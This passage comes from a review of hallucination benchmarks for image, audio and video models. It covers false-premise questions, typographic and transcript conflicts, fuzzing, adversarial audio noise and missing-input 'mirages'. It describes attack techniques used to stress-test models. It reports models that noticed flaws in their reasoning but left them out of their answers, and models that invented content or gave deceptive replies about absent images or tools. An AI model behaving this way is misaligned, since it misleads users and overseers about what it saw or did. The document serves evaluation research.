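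POPE can show that plausible absent objects are harder to reject, but it never takes one for granted. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, added such questions in HalluScope, which they released in April. Each image has four questions. For a photograph of a baseball game, they are:

- whether the image contains a baseball bat, which is present;
- whether it contains a statue, a random absent object;
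- whether it contains a baseball cap, a plausible absent object;
- what logo appears on the batter's baseball cap.

To find plausible objects, Khayatan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

P(a) is the share of images that contain object a, and P(a,b) is the share that contain both objects. Suppose caps appear in 2% of images and bats in 1%. If they were unrelated, both would appear in 0.02% of images. If both actually appear in 0.5%, that is 25 times the expected share, and the PMI is ln 25, or about 3.2. The researchers score each candidate by adding up its positive PMI values with everything in the picture, then choose the highest-scoring candidate that is absent. POPE's adversarial version uses raw counts, which favour objects that are common everywhere, such as people. PMI corrects for this, so the chosen objects have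 a more specific link to the scene.

HalluScope has one set of 3,000 images with objects from COCO's labels and another with objects from an automatic detector. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the COCO set. In the last column, an answer is correct if it rejects the false premise.

| Model | Present | Random absent | Plausible absent | Plausible absent, presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
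| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

Khayatan and colleagues attribute the drop for plausible objects to the models' knowledge of which objects usually appear together, since the first two columns show that the models recognize objects well enough. That is probably only part of the reason. The plausible objects may also be harder to rule out by sight, since a batting helmet looks a good deal like a cap, while nothing at a baseball game looks much like a statue. The further drop in the last column is easier to interpret because the image and the object stay the same, so neither poor recognition nor plausibility can account for it.

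When the automatic check for an object was inconclusive, Khayatan and colleagues used Qwen2-VL-7B to check whether the object was there, and rejected candidates that it identified as present. Qwen2-VL-7B is also one of the models under test, and this filter may have helped it get the best score on plausible absent objects. The judge, GPT-5 mini, receives the reply and the object's name but not the question. A reply of "red" to a question about the colour of a chair accepts the premise, but the judge could count it as a rejection because it mentions no chair. The judge's instructions also treat uncertain replies as rejections. The models may therefore accept false premises more often than the table shows.

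### PVFH-Bench uses look-alikes

*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) tests visual similarity directly. It draws on the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus's 1975 finding that people are more likely to report having seen an absent object if an earlier question presupposed it. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-Plus name, for each of 258 COCO photographs, one visible object and an absent object that resembles it. In one photograph, a person on a bench holds a newspaper, and the absent object is a magazine.

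Each photograph has four questions. Those with a false premise ask about the position of an absent object, for example whether the magazine is mainly in the upper or the lower half of the picture, so both answers offered are wrong. Wang and colleagues tested ten models, then reran five of them in a mode that writes out reasoning before answering. Their published averages cover all 15 runs. The last column gives averages for only the ten runs without reasoning, calculated from the individual scores.

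| Question | All 15 runs (% correct) | Ten models without reasoning (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Present object, asked directly | 97.36 | 97.2 |
| Absent look-alike, asked directly | 77.78 | 76.0 |
| Ordinary absent object, presupposed | 72.76 | 71.9 |
| Absent look-alike, presupposed | 43.51 | 45.2 |

The last two rows use the same photographs, question templates and judge, and differ only in the absent object. Replacing an ordinary object with a look-alike lowers accuracy by 29.25 points. To check whether this depends on the judge, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini regrade the ten non-reasoning models. The drop was 27.99 points, close to the 26.7 points under the original judge for the same models. Bad labels can't explain the result either, because a human audit found that 113 of 114 supposedly absent objects were absent.

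Scores vary widely between models. On presupposed look-alikes, Qwen3.5-Plus got 74.8% right and Gemma-3-4B got 1.9%. Qwen3.5-Plus chose the object pairs, which might have given it an advantage, although it still ranked first under the second judge. The suite includes no OpenAI, Anthropic or Google Gemini models.

In the hardest condition, accuracy fell from 60.9% without reasoning to 40.2% with it for the five models tested both ways, and from 74.8% to 36.8% for Qwen3.5-Plus. In more than two thirds of the errors made with reasoning, the same model had correctly answered that the object was absent when asked directly. In one published example, the question was whether a license plate was to the left or right of a street sign. Qwen3.5-Plus's reasoning included statements that there was no license plate and that it had to answer anyway, followed by guesses about which nearby sign the user might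 mean. Its final answer was that the license plate was on the right.

### Pointing out a flaw without being asked

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMPCBench*, measured how often models notice a problem and keep quiet about it, as in the license plate example, but on a much wider range of inputs. Their test extended to images a method that already existed for text. They used language models to insert flaws into exam-style questions in nine subjects, from mathematics to medicine. Of about 12,000 candidates, 3,146 passed checks by other models and three graduate students.

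The inputs have 12 kinds of flaw. Some contain a statement that contradicts the image, some pair the question with an unrelated picture, and others are too vague to answer. One example pairs a question about a structure at the base of the skull with a geometric diagram. GPT-5.2 answered confidently, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected the mismatch and requested clarification.

The prompt does not tell the model to look for mistakes. Only an explicit objection counts, so a model that silently corrects the problem gets no credit. On average, the 14 models pointed out the flaw in 33.2% of cases, with rates from 14.9% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision to 60.0% for the largest Qwen3-VL model. The rate was 28.2% for GPT-5.2, 37.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 40.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

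A model can spot some of the flaws, such as two contradictory sentences, without using the image, so these rates don't measure grounding alone. MMPCBench also has no unflawed inputs as a control, so Qwen3-VL's lead may partly reflect a greater tendency to report flaws in any input.

For five of the models, Li and colleagues also compared the written reasoning with the final answer. The reasoning identified the flaw in 47% of cases, but the answer did so in only 28%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out 28% of the flaws it had identified in its reasoning, and Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision left out 68%. The models had already found these flaws, so better perception would not have prevented the omissions. This suggests that a wrong answer in an attack suite can come from a tendency to avoid contradicting the user as well as from a failure to check the input.

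### Comparing images with sound

The table compares the average percentage of absent things that models accepted in each of three suites. The AHA-Eval figures exclude clips with planted speech, the HalluScope figures cover the COCO set, and the PVFH-Bench figures cover the ten models without reasoning. "Tempting" means suited to the scene in AHA-Eval and HalluScope, and similar to a visible object in PVFH-Bench.

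| Absent thing | AHA-Eval (sound) | HalluScope (images) | PVFH-Bench (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, asked directly | 26 | 7 | not tested |
| Random, presupposed | 76 | not tested | 28 |
| Tempting, asked directly | 39 | 30 | 24 |
| Tempting, presupposed | 82 | 60 | 55 |

As with sound, questions that presuppose an absent thing mislead models more often than questions that ask whether it is present. This holds for every model in HalluScope and for all 15 runs in PVFH-Bench. On direct questions, tempting absent things also mislead all five models in HalluScope more often than random ones do, as was true of most models in AHA-Eval.

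In both media, reasoning also seems to help when the question is whether something exists, and to hurt when the question presupposes that it does and asks about something else. When Seth and colleagues told Qwen2.5-Omni to think step by step, the attack success rate on random sounds fell from 24% to 14% for direct questions but rose from 69% to 83% for questions that presupposed the sound. In PVFH-Bench, reasoning made the five models with a reasoning mode an average of two points better at denying look-alikes when asked directly, but 21 points worse when the question presupposed them.

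Audio and image models differ most clearly on questions that presuppose a random thing. Audio models accepted 76% of these things, almost as many as the plausible ones, while image models accepted only 28%, about half their rate for look-alikes. So the finding that acceptance depends almost entirely on the question's wording, and very little on which sound it names, doesn't carry over to images. One possible reason is that a look-alike gives the model something real to describe, while a plausible sound may have no counterpart in the recording. Another is that sounds can be brief or faint, which makes it harder to be sure that one is missing. Neither suite was designed to distinguish between these explanations.

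As with the audio tests, rates from different suites are not directly comparable. Changing the judge alone can shift a score substantially. Seed-2.0-Lite often denied that the look-alike was there and then gave the position of something else. PVFH-Bench's original judge accepted many of these mixed replies, but GPT-5.4 mini did not, so switching to it lowered the model's score on presupposed look-alikes from 69% to 54%. Reported scores can differ even on a fixed set of yes/no questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B averages 80% on POPE according to Allouche and Keshet, and 88% according to Khayatan and colleagues.

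Allouche and Keshet made a fairer comparison by testing one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, on both images and sound. They used direct questions, with the absent things chosen at random. The model's F1 was 86% on POPE (images) and 89% on Audio Hallucination QA (sound), so sound is no harder than images for this model when the question is direct. Neither HalluScope nor PVFH-Bench includes Qwen2.5-Omni, so there is no matching comparison for questions that presuppose an absent thing.

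## Misleading inputs, planted by hand or found by search

In HalluScope and PVFH-Bench, the false cue is in the question and the picture is an ordinary photograph. Testers can also put the cue in the input itself, as the Audio Hallucination Attacks suite does by planting speech. They can write a wrong word in a picture, supply a transcript that differs from the speech, or replace a video's soundtrack. Some testers use a program to search for the inputs that mislead a model most often.

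### The right answer when sources conflict

A model that follows misleading text makes an error only when the question is about what the image or sound shows. If a picture shows an apple with a label reading "pear", for example, "pear" is the wrong answer when the model is asked which fruit is in the picture, but the right one when it is asked what the label says.

Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, state this rule formally for models that take several streams of input, such as pictures and sound. Let $M_d$ be the stream that question Q refers to and $M_{\bar d}$ the other one. A model follows the question if

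$$p(A\mid Q,M_d,M_{\bar d}) = p(A\mid Q,M_d,M'_{\bar d})\quad\text{for every } M'_{\bar d}.$$

In words, replacing the stream that the question is not about should leave the answer probabilities unchanged.

Some questions have no right answer when picture and sound conflict. For example, "Is the cello in the video always playing?" depends on both, so Ma and Lin leave it out when the two come from different clips. *AVID* (2026) instead makes the conflict the subject of its questions, testing whether models can detect, locate and explain mismatches between a video and its sound.

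Trusting the text can also be sensible, since a caption may be more reliable than a blurred photograph, and a transcript more reliable than a noisy recording. A fair test therefore has to specify which source the model should follow, in the question or the instructions.

### Words written in a picture

The best-known attacks of this kind, called typographic attacks, began with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with written descriptions. In 2021, Goh and colleagues found that sticking a handwritten label on an object could make CLIP classify the object as whatever the label named. According to *QuISE* (2026), later work extended these attacks to models that write free-form answers, sometimes by having a model write the misleading text.

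The main recent benchmark is SCAM, by Westerhoff and colleagues, which includes words added by software and words photographed in real scenes. The photographed words matter because a model might react oddly to pasted text that would never appear in practice. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, reports that SCAM tested 99 vision-language models and that the misleading words lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

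As with planted speech, a model can be misled only if it uses the input. When it is misled, it confuses a written word with the thing the word names. *Not What You Asked For* also describes research that traced this effect in CLIP to particular attention heads in the later layers of the image encoder, which pass information about written words into the vector used for classification. In systems built on such an encoder, the confusion can therefore start before the language model receives any input.

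### A transcript that contradicts the recording

Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, tested conflicts between speech and text with 57,602 items in eight languages. Each item pairs a short speech recording with a transcript that has one detail changed. For example, the speaker might mention three cats and the transcript five. The model must then choose between the two numbers when asked how many cats there are. The prompt includes a warning that the transcript may be wrong and an instruction to answer from the recording, so the right answer is clear.

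Billa measures the text dominance ratio, the share of valid answers that follow the transcript. The ratio was 16.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 23.2% for GPT-4o, 48.8% for Ultravox and 63.2% for Qwen2-Audio. All four are now older models.

In a control experiment, Billa replaced the recording with its automatic transcript, so that the model had two conflicting texts and the same advice about which to trust. The ratio fell to 1.6% for Gemini and 0.9% for GPT-4o. So both models can follow the instruction, but they do so much less reliably when the trustworthy source is a recording.

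Part of each ratio is ordinary error, because the models had only two answers to choose from and any error counts as following the transcript. Given the recording without a transcript, Gemini still chose the wrong answer about 3% of the time and Qwen2-Audio about 22%. Such errors could account for a third of Qwen2-Audio's ratio but only a sixth of Gemini's.

Gemini's ratio also varied with language, from 8% in English to 30% in Japanese and 32% in Chinese. Faulty items are unlikely to explain this, because native speakers rejected one of 40 sampled items in English and three of 40 in Japanese, a much smaller difference. Qwen2-Audio, by contrast, followed the transcript more often in English than in Japanese or Chinese.

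The wording of the warning mattered a great deal. On the English and Japanese items, telling Gemini that someone had deliberately corrupted the transcript cut the ratio from 19% to 3.8%, while telling it to ignore the transcript completely cut the ratio only to 7.9%. Making Gemini write down what it heard before answering raised the ratio to 33%, surprisingly, since that step should direct it to the recording. Billa suggests that this step makes the model rely more on text.

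Models also follow misleading text about sounds other than speech. *When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025) found that six audio models relied substantially more on text than on sound when the two conflicted. Billa notes that adding a false description changed up to 98% of a model's answers on some of that paper's tasks.

### A soundtrack that contradicts the video

In ordinary videos, the picture and the sound usually support the same answer, so a model asked which instrument is playing can answer from the picture alone. To separate the two, Ma and Lin take a pair of clips with different answers to the same question and test all four combinations of picture and sound.

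For each combination, they compute a margin, which is the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. Suppose the question is "Is there a cello sound?" and a model produces these margins in favour of "yes":

| | Cello sound | Trumpet sound |
|---|---|---|
| Cello in the picture | +4 | 0 |
| Trumpet in the picture | 0 | −4 |

Write $m_{ct}$ for the margin with a cello in the picture and a trumpet in the sound, and so on. The effects of the audio and of the picture are

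$$E_A=\tfrac12[(m_{cc}-m_{ct})+(m_{tc}-m_{tt})],\qquad E_V=\tfrac12[(m_{cc}-m_{tc})+(m_{ct}-m_{tt})].$$

Both equal 4 here. Ma and Lin's "Shortcut Index" is the picture's share of the total, $|E_V|/(|E_A|+|E_V|)$, which is one half. If the model had used only the sound, both margins in the cello-sound column would be +4, both in the other column would be −4, and the index would be zero. That sound-only model would give the same answers as this one on the two ordinary clips.

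Ma and Lin used questions about musical performances to test several versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, along with MiniCPM-o 2.6. The index was close to one half for every model tested, meaning that the picture influenced answers about the sound roughly as much as the sound did. These are all fairly small open models. The method needs answer probabilities, so it can't easily be applied to most commercial systems.

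The same weakness appears when models describe a clip freely. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, took 500 clips and gave half of them the soundtrack of another clip. They asked models to describe what they saw and heard, and a language model scored the descriptions against human captions. The score for sound was 60% on matched clips and 23% on mismatched ones for the smaller version of Qwen2.5-Omni. (The paper gives 56% as the largest relative drop for any model, but a fall from 60% to 23% is a drop of 62%.)

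In *When Eyes and Ears Disagree*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) removed a sound instead of replacing it. They muted one instrument in videos of several instruments playing, told the model that some instrument had been muted, and asked whether the one they had muted was audible. Qwen2.5-Omni wrongly answered "yes" 90% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 71% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 32%. The Pro figure is uncertain because the paper's text gives 38%. The test has only 73 questions and no positive controls, since the correct answer is always "no".

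An older benchmark, AVHBench, avoids this problem. According to *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs* (2026), it has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers and tests both visible objects that suggest sounds and sounds that suggest visible objects. *AVI-Bench* (2026) also has tasks in both directions, and it reports that most models did better on them when the researchers removed the stream that the question was not about. The extra stream had misled these models, so their scores on the full videos understate how many of the questions they could answer.

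### From fixed items to searches

In all these tests, the researchers choose the false cue before running the model. A search instead uses the model's replies to decide which inputs to try next or which to keep.

*AutoHallusion*, by Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024), automatically builds images that contradict a language model's predictions about a scene, for example by adding an out-of-place object or removing an expected one. It then tests multimodal models with questions about that object. *DASH*, by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), searches large collections of real photographs for pictures likely to mislead a model about a chosen object. It keeps those where the model reports the object but a separate detector does not find it, and groups similar ones together. The groups reveal systematic errors that a designer might not have guessed.

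Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* that such methods still use predefined settings and are too easy for stronger models. They borrow fuzzing from software engineering, where one program feeds altered inputs to another until the second one fails.

### How the fuzzing works

Zhou and colleagues begin with 2,170 image-question pairs, most of them adapted from existing benchmarks. Some are about objects in the image, while others test how a model handles flawed requests, such as a question about the last digit of pi, or whether it invents facts and references. They then apply a set of mutations that make each pair harder and are meant to leave the right answer unchanged.

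- The text mutations add irrelevant material, pile up redundant conditions, complicate the grammar, mention a wrong answer only to deny it, or cite an authority.
- The image mutations add stickers, logos or writing around the picture, supply several altered or degraded copies of it, or mix in unrelated pictures with an instruction to use only one.

A recipe specifies up to five text mutations and up to five image mutations, and how strongly to apply them. The program searches for a separate recipe for each type of error and question format, using 20% of the items. Its simpler method, hill climbing, starts with a random recipe, changes it slightly, and keeps the new version if the model hallucinates at least as much on a sample of four items. It repeats this 16 times.

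The other method treats the recipes as slot machines with unknown payouts, which statisticians call a multi-armed bandit. The program creates 1,024 recipes and tries each on four items. It then runs 16 more trials, each time choosing the recipe with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(t+1)}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average hallucination score of recipe i so far, $n_i$ is how often the program has tried it, and t is the number of the current trial. The second term favours recipes with few trials. Finally, the program tests the top three on all the search items in the group and keeps the best.

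The program keeps one winning recipe for each group, rather than the individual items that fooled the model, and applies it to the benchmark. It can therefore generate new test items indefinitely, but the choice of recipe is partly luck. If every recipe fooled the model half the time, about 64 of the 1,024 would still fool it on all of their first four items, and 16 more trials would hardly help distinguish them.

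The table gives the percentage of replies that Zhou and colleagues' scoring counts as hallucinations. "No search" seems to mean mutations that the program did not adapt to the model.

| Model | Original items | No search | Hill climbing | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.8 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.7 | 39.8 | 49.2 | 49.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.7 | 34.3 | 36.4 | 38.7 |
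| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.0 | not usable | 48.9 | 51.3 |

Every model does worse on the mutated items. For the three models with complete figures, roughly half of the decline occurs without any search. The published "no search" figures for Gemini match the bandit figures for Qwen3-VL-8B in all 15 columns, so one set is presumably a copying error.

The effect varies widely by type of question, which the totals don't show. With the bandit's recipes, GPT-5.2's rate on object questions rises from 23% to 59%, but its rate falls from 46% to 25% on flawed requests and from 86% to 23% on questions it should refuse to answer. Zhou and colleagues write that refusals worsen most under fuzzing, yet with these recipes refusals improve for three of the four models. Perhaps the added conditions, such as an instruction to rely only on visible content, make a model more cautious. A recipe may contain no mutations,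 so the search could have done better on these questions by leaving them unchanged.

The increase on object questions is also hard to interpret. A sticker can add an object to the picture, and a change of artistic style can alter a colour the question is about. The process runs without human intervention, so some of the apparent hallucinations may be correct descriptions of the altered image. The scoring also agrees with human annotators only 74% of the time.

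### Noise computed to break a model

Some searches alter the numbers that represent an input without adding false content that a person could recognise. *SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that take video with sound in this way, changing only the audio track.

The attacker has full access to the model and adds a noise signal δ to the recording, with no value in δ larger than a limit ε. A program calculates how a small change to δ would affect a chosen target, such as the probability of the right answer or the audio encoder's output, and adjusts δ to make the model do worse. Repeating this many times produces one noise signal that the attacker can add to many recordings.

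Hussain and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. Against VideoLLaMA2, their strongest attack reached 96% on AVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about videos, but only 14% on questions about musical performances. A version of the noise trained on the musical questions reached 89% on them. Noise computed for one model also had limited effect on others. In the published version of the paper, the attacks still worked under simulated room acoustics.

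The abstract describes some successful attacks as having low perceptual distortion, with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 0 decibels. At 0 decibels the noise is as strong as the recording, so a listener could easily notice it.

These failures are different from answering "yellow" without looking at the banana, because a model that ignored the soundtrack would be unaffected by the noise. If VideoLLaMA2 had only lost the sound and relied on its prior, it would still have had the video and the answer options, and should have kept more than 4% of its correct answers. The noise seems to have pushed it towards wrong ones. Its answers depended on features of the audio that have nothing to do with what a person hears. This is fragile perception, and it may be weak evidence of how much the model relies on its prior.

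Unlike a swapped soundtrack, noise doesn't make the audio and video conflict. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026) makes this point about training methods that add noise to either one. The noisy version still broadly matches the original, so these methods do little to stop a model from inventing sounds based on the picture.

### Fixed items and searched items

A search finds more failures than a fixed list because it selects inputs that fool the model, which also makes its failure rate hard to interpret. Suppose a model wrongly reports a dog in 1% of ordinary photographs without one. A program that checks 100,000 such photographs and keeps the failures will collect about 1,000, and the attack success rate on them will be 100%. Only the 1% estimates how often a user would meet the problem, and a tester needs a random sample of ordinary inputs to measure it.

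Comparing models is also difficult. A suite built from one model's failures is biased against that model, since its rivals may fail just as often on other pictures. If the program searches separately for each model, each faces different items, and its score depends partly on how well the search went. Fixed, handmade items give every model the same test, but developers may train on them, knowingly or not, and the items' designers can include only the failures they think of.

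Fixed suites don't measure ordinary failure rates either if their designers chose the items to be misleading. Few users label an apple "pear" or give a cello the sound of a trumpet. Failures found by search are most useful for deciding what to test next. Once DASH has found a group of similar photographs that mislead a model, a tester can collect new photographs of the same kind, without first checking the model's answers, and measure how often the model fails on them.

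## Removing the input to see whether the model notices

The simplest attack is to ask about a picture without sending one. The model should point out that the picture is missing. Poor vision can't explain a failure to do so, because there is nothing to see. The attack is also easy to build, since it needs no images, editing or labels.

### Phantom-0

Asadi and colleagues built a test of this kind called Phantom-0. It has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, on subjects such as chest X-rays, license plates, satellite views, circuit diagrams and paintings. The model receives each question as plain text with no further instructions. Some questions, such as which phase the moon is in, would make sense without a picture, so the researchers added a sentence to these telling the model to answer from the image.

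Their measure, the mirage rate, is the share of replies that neither mention the missing image nor express any uncertainty. The models they tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. Averaged over the categories, the rates were above 60%. The researchers then told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a kind of instruction common in benchmark tests. Most of the rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

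The invented details were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas license plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro identified a newspaper as Spanish at one reasoning setting and as Chinese at a lower one.

These questions are implicit queries, like the audio suite's question about seagulls, but they presuppose a whole picture instead of one sound. A request to read "the license plate shown", for example, assumes that there is a picture. The added instruction presupposes the picture again, which may be why it makes mirages more common instead of prompting the model to check. Phantom-0 does not include the matching explicit query, "Did I attach a picture?" If models usually answered that correctly, their failures on Phantom-0 would come from accepting a premise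 they were able to reject.

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models under test, and its judging instructions can cause it to miss mirages or to count replies that aren't mirages. The reply "This is probably a fiddle-leaf fig" describes a plant that isn't there, but might not count as a mirage because it includes the word "probably". A refusal to interpret medical scans could count as one, even though it describes nothing, because it doesn't mention the missing image. Asadi and colleagues don't describe any human check of the judge's decisions, so we don't know how common these errors are.

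Phantom-0 also doesn't repeat its questions with pictures as positive controls, so a model that always claimed to have received no picture would get a perfect mirage rate of 0%. This is a realistic worry, since Gemini 2.5 Flash answered one HalluAudio question by asking for a recording that the testers had supplied.

A high mirage rate doesn't show that a model ignores the pictures it receives. Suppose a model correctly reports the colour of every banana it is shown, but answers "yellow" when there is no photograph. Its answers about photographs are grounded, but it doesn't check that a photograph exists. Another model might report every missing photograph and still call every banana it is shown yellow. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

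### Invented diagnoses

Without an image, a model can base its answer only on the prompt and its training, so repeating a question many times shows the range of its prior. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis, but supplied no image. They did this for five kinds of image (a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide) and ran each request 200 times with different random seeds.

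"Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases taken together were much more common than either. They included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

The researchers describe this as a bias towards disease, but it is unclear what an unbiased model would answer. People rarely ask for a diagnosis of a mole that doesn't worry them, and the medical images in textbooks and journals probably show far more illness than a random sample of patients would. The prompt also asked for a diagnosis and falsely stated that it came with one image. The tendency may not extend to other models or prompts. In a published example from Phantom-0, GPT-5 wrote a full report on a nonexistent chest X-ray, with no abnormal findings.

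The danger to a patient doesn't depend on the explanation. Someone whose photograph of a mole fails to upload would effectively get a random draw from the model's prior. A false diagnosis of melanoma could cause fear and an unnecessary appointment, and a false "normal" could delay treatment.

### Mirages and ordinary hallucinations

Asadi and colleagues argue that a mirage differs in kind from a hallucination. In their account, a model that hallucinates adds unsupported details within a valid situation, such as an invented citation in an essay or an extra object in a real photograph. A model that produces a mirage acts as though it has an input it was never given, and bases the rest of the conversation on it. They add that a mirage can be correct in every sense, since the model may still reach the right answer.

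That last claim is hard to accept, because a mirage always contains at least one hallucination, even when the final answer is right. Suppose a user asks about a slide but forgets to attach it, and the model answers "kidney", saying it can see the filtering units typical of kidney tissue. The forgotten slide may well show a kidney, but the model has still described tissue it was never shown.

The boundary is also unclear. In HalluAudio, GPT-4o-Audio received a recording of noise and invented a speech, so it had an input, but one that didn't contain what it reported. Another mixed case arises when a user asks for a comparison of two scans but attaches only one, since half of the comparison could be accurate. There is also no direct evidence that mirages have a separate cause inside the model, and the researchers describe their own account of the mechanism as inferential.

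Distinguishing mirages from hallucinations about real pictures is still useful in practice, because the two need different fixes. Better vision would reduce many hallucinations about real pictures, since a system has to interpret a photograph to tell whether it contains a dog. It would do nothing for mirages, but ordinary software can check whether a message contains a photograph by counting the attachments.

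### Why asking for a guess lowers the score

Testers can withhold the image silently, which Asadi and colleagues call mirage-mode, or tell the model that the image is no longer there, which they call guess-mode. They compared the two using GPT-5.1 on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects). In guess-mode, they also asked the model to take its best guess and write down its reason.

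GPT-5.1 got between 44% and 48% of the questions right in mirage-mode and did worse on all three benchmarks when asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher in mirage-mode in 23 subjects, higher in guess-mode in five, and the same in two. If the prompts were equally good and the subjects independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 1,100 times. The difference is therefore probably real for this model, but its cause is uncertain.

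The researchers' explanation is that benchmarks contain hidden cues, such as patterns in how questions and answer options were written. They think a model asked to guess relies on reasons it can state, while a model that behaves as though it has an image also uses these cues. In support, they found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both benchmarks they tried, which suggests that the model had learned something about those tests. But the standard instructions for GPT-5.1 named the benchmark in both modes, so the result doesn't show that asking for a guess stops a model from using what it has learned.

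The same drop could occur because a model that detects a missing scan may decline to answer a medical question, and a scorer looking for a letter would mark that wrong. If a model with 45% accuracy declined a random tenth of the questions, its score would fall by 4.5 points even if it answered the rest as accurately as before. The instructions required the model to choose one option, which should have limited refusals, and counting them would show whether they affected the score.

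The change of prompt may also matter in other ways. Only guess-mode asked for a written reason, and a request for a "best guess" may lead a reasoning model to spend less effort on the question. The guess-mode instructions were contradictory, first telling the model to answer from an image and then that there was none.

Another possibility is that imagining a picture helps the model answer. A question that describes a patient's symptoms narrows down what the scan would probably show, and writing out a typical scan might lead the model to the diagnosis. Freshly written questions, in a style unlike any existing benchmark, could help separate this explanation from the hidden-cue one. The advantage of mirage-mode should mostly disappear on these questions if it comes from patterns in the benchmarks, and should remain if it comes from imagining a typical case.

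Whatever the cause, a tester who asks a model to guess in order to find the questions that need no image will probably miss some. It is safer to remove the image and run the questions both with and without an instruction to guess.

### What OpenAI reports

Developers also test models with missing inputs and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. The card counts any reply that misrepresents what the model thought or did as deceptive. OpenAI's grading classed 87% of replies from o3, an earlier reasoning model, as deceptive, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version.

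OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, and some depended on web tools that the trainers had disabled. Others were requests with important content removed, to imitate cases such as a question about a missing image. With broken browsing tools, the rate of deceptive replies fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for GPT-5.

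These results suggest that training can greatly reduce mirages, at least in situations similar to the training. They don't establish that GPT-5 notices missing images in general. Asadi and colleagues tested it, among other models, on Phantom-0 and report mirage rates above 60%. Both findings can be right. OpenAI's figure covers only the reasoning version, while the Phantom-0 tests also included models with little or no reasoning. A detailed question about a chart may also make the missing image more obvious than a short request to identify a bird does. The two judges also used different criteria, since one classified deception and the other checked for any sign of doubt.

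The card's table has no control in which the chart was included, so it doesn't show whether the training also made GPT-5 more likely to claim that a chart was missing when it was there.

### What Anthropic reports

In April 2026, Anthropic described two sets of 500 prompts in its card for Claude Mythos Preview. Prompts in one set ask the model to do tasks it has no tool for, such as running code or querying a database. Prompts in the other refer to missing material. They might name an attachment that isn't there, contain a template with an unfilled blank, or mention a conversation that never happened. The model should ask for the missing material instead of inventing it.

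The card for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic published in June, gives results for four models. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each model did not invent anything.

| Model | Missing tool | Missing material |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95 | 91 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85 | 94 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87 | 82 |

Mythos 5 invented missing material on 18% of the prompts, three times the rate of Mythos Preview. The difference, about 90 prompts compared with 30, is too large to be due to chance. Claude Fable 5, the version for general release, is the same underlying model with more safeguards.

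Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline, which helped it on factual questions but hurt it here. This explanation fits the results for missing material better than those for missing tools, where Mythos 5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview.

These percentages can't be compared with the mirage rates on Phantom-0, because the prompts are text and refer to other things besides absent attachments. Anthropic also built the sets from prompts on which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, tended to hallucinate. This makes them harder than ordinary requests, so the rates don't estimate how often users would encounter the problem.

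Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 5, from the end of June, and Claude Opus 5, from July, no longer list a separate test of missing context in their sections on honesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has a broader measure called "input hallucination". One AI model runs about 4,100 simulated sessions with the model under test, and another judges how far the tested model invented or misrepresented the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages.

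On this measure, Mythos 5.1 did significantly better than earlier models. But the measure combines inventing a file with misreporting one that exists. The judge also scores nearly every session on it, including many where the problem is unlikely to arise, and Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are often hard to interpret. So we can't tell from the improvement whether the 18% rate for missing material has fallen.

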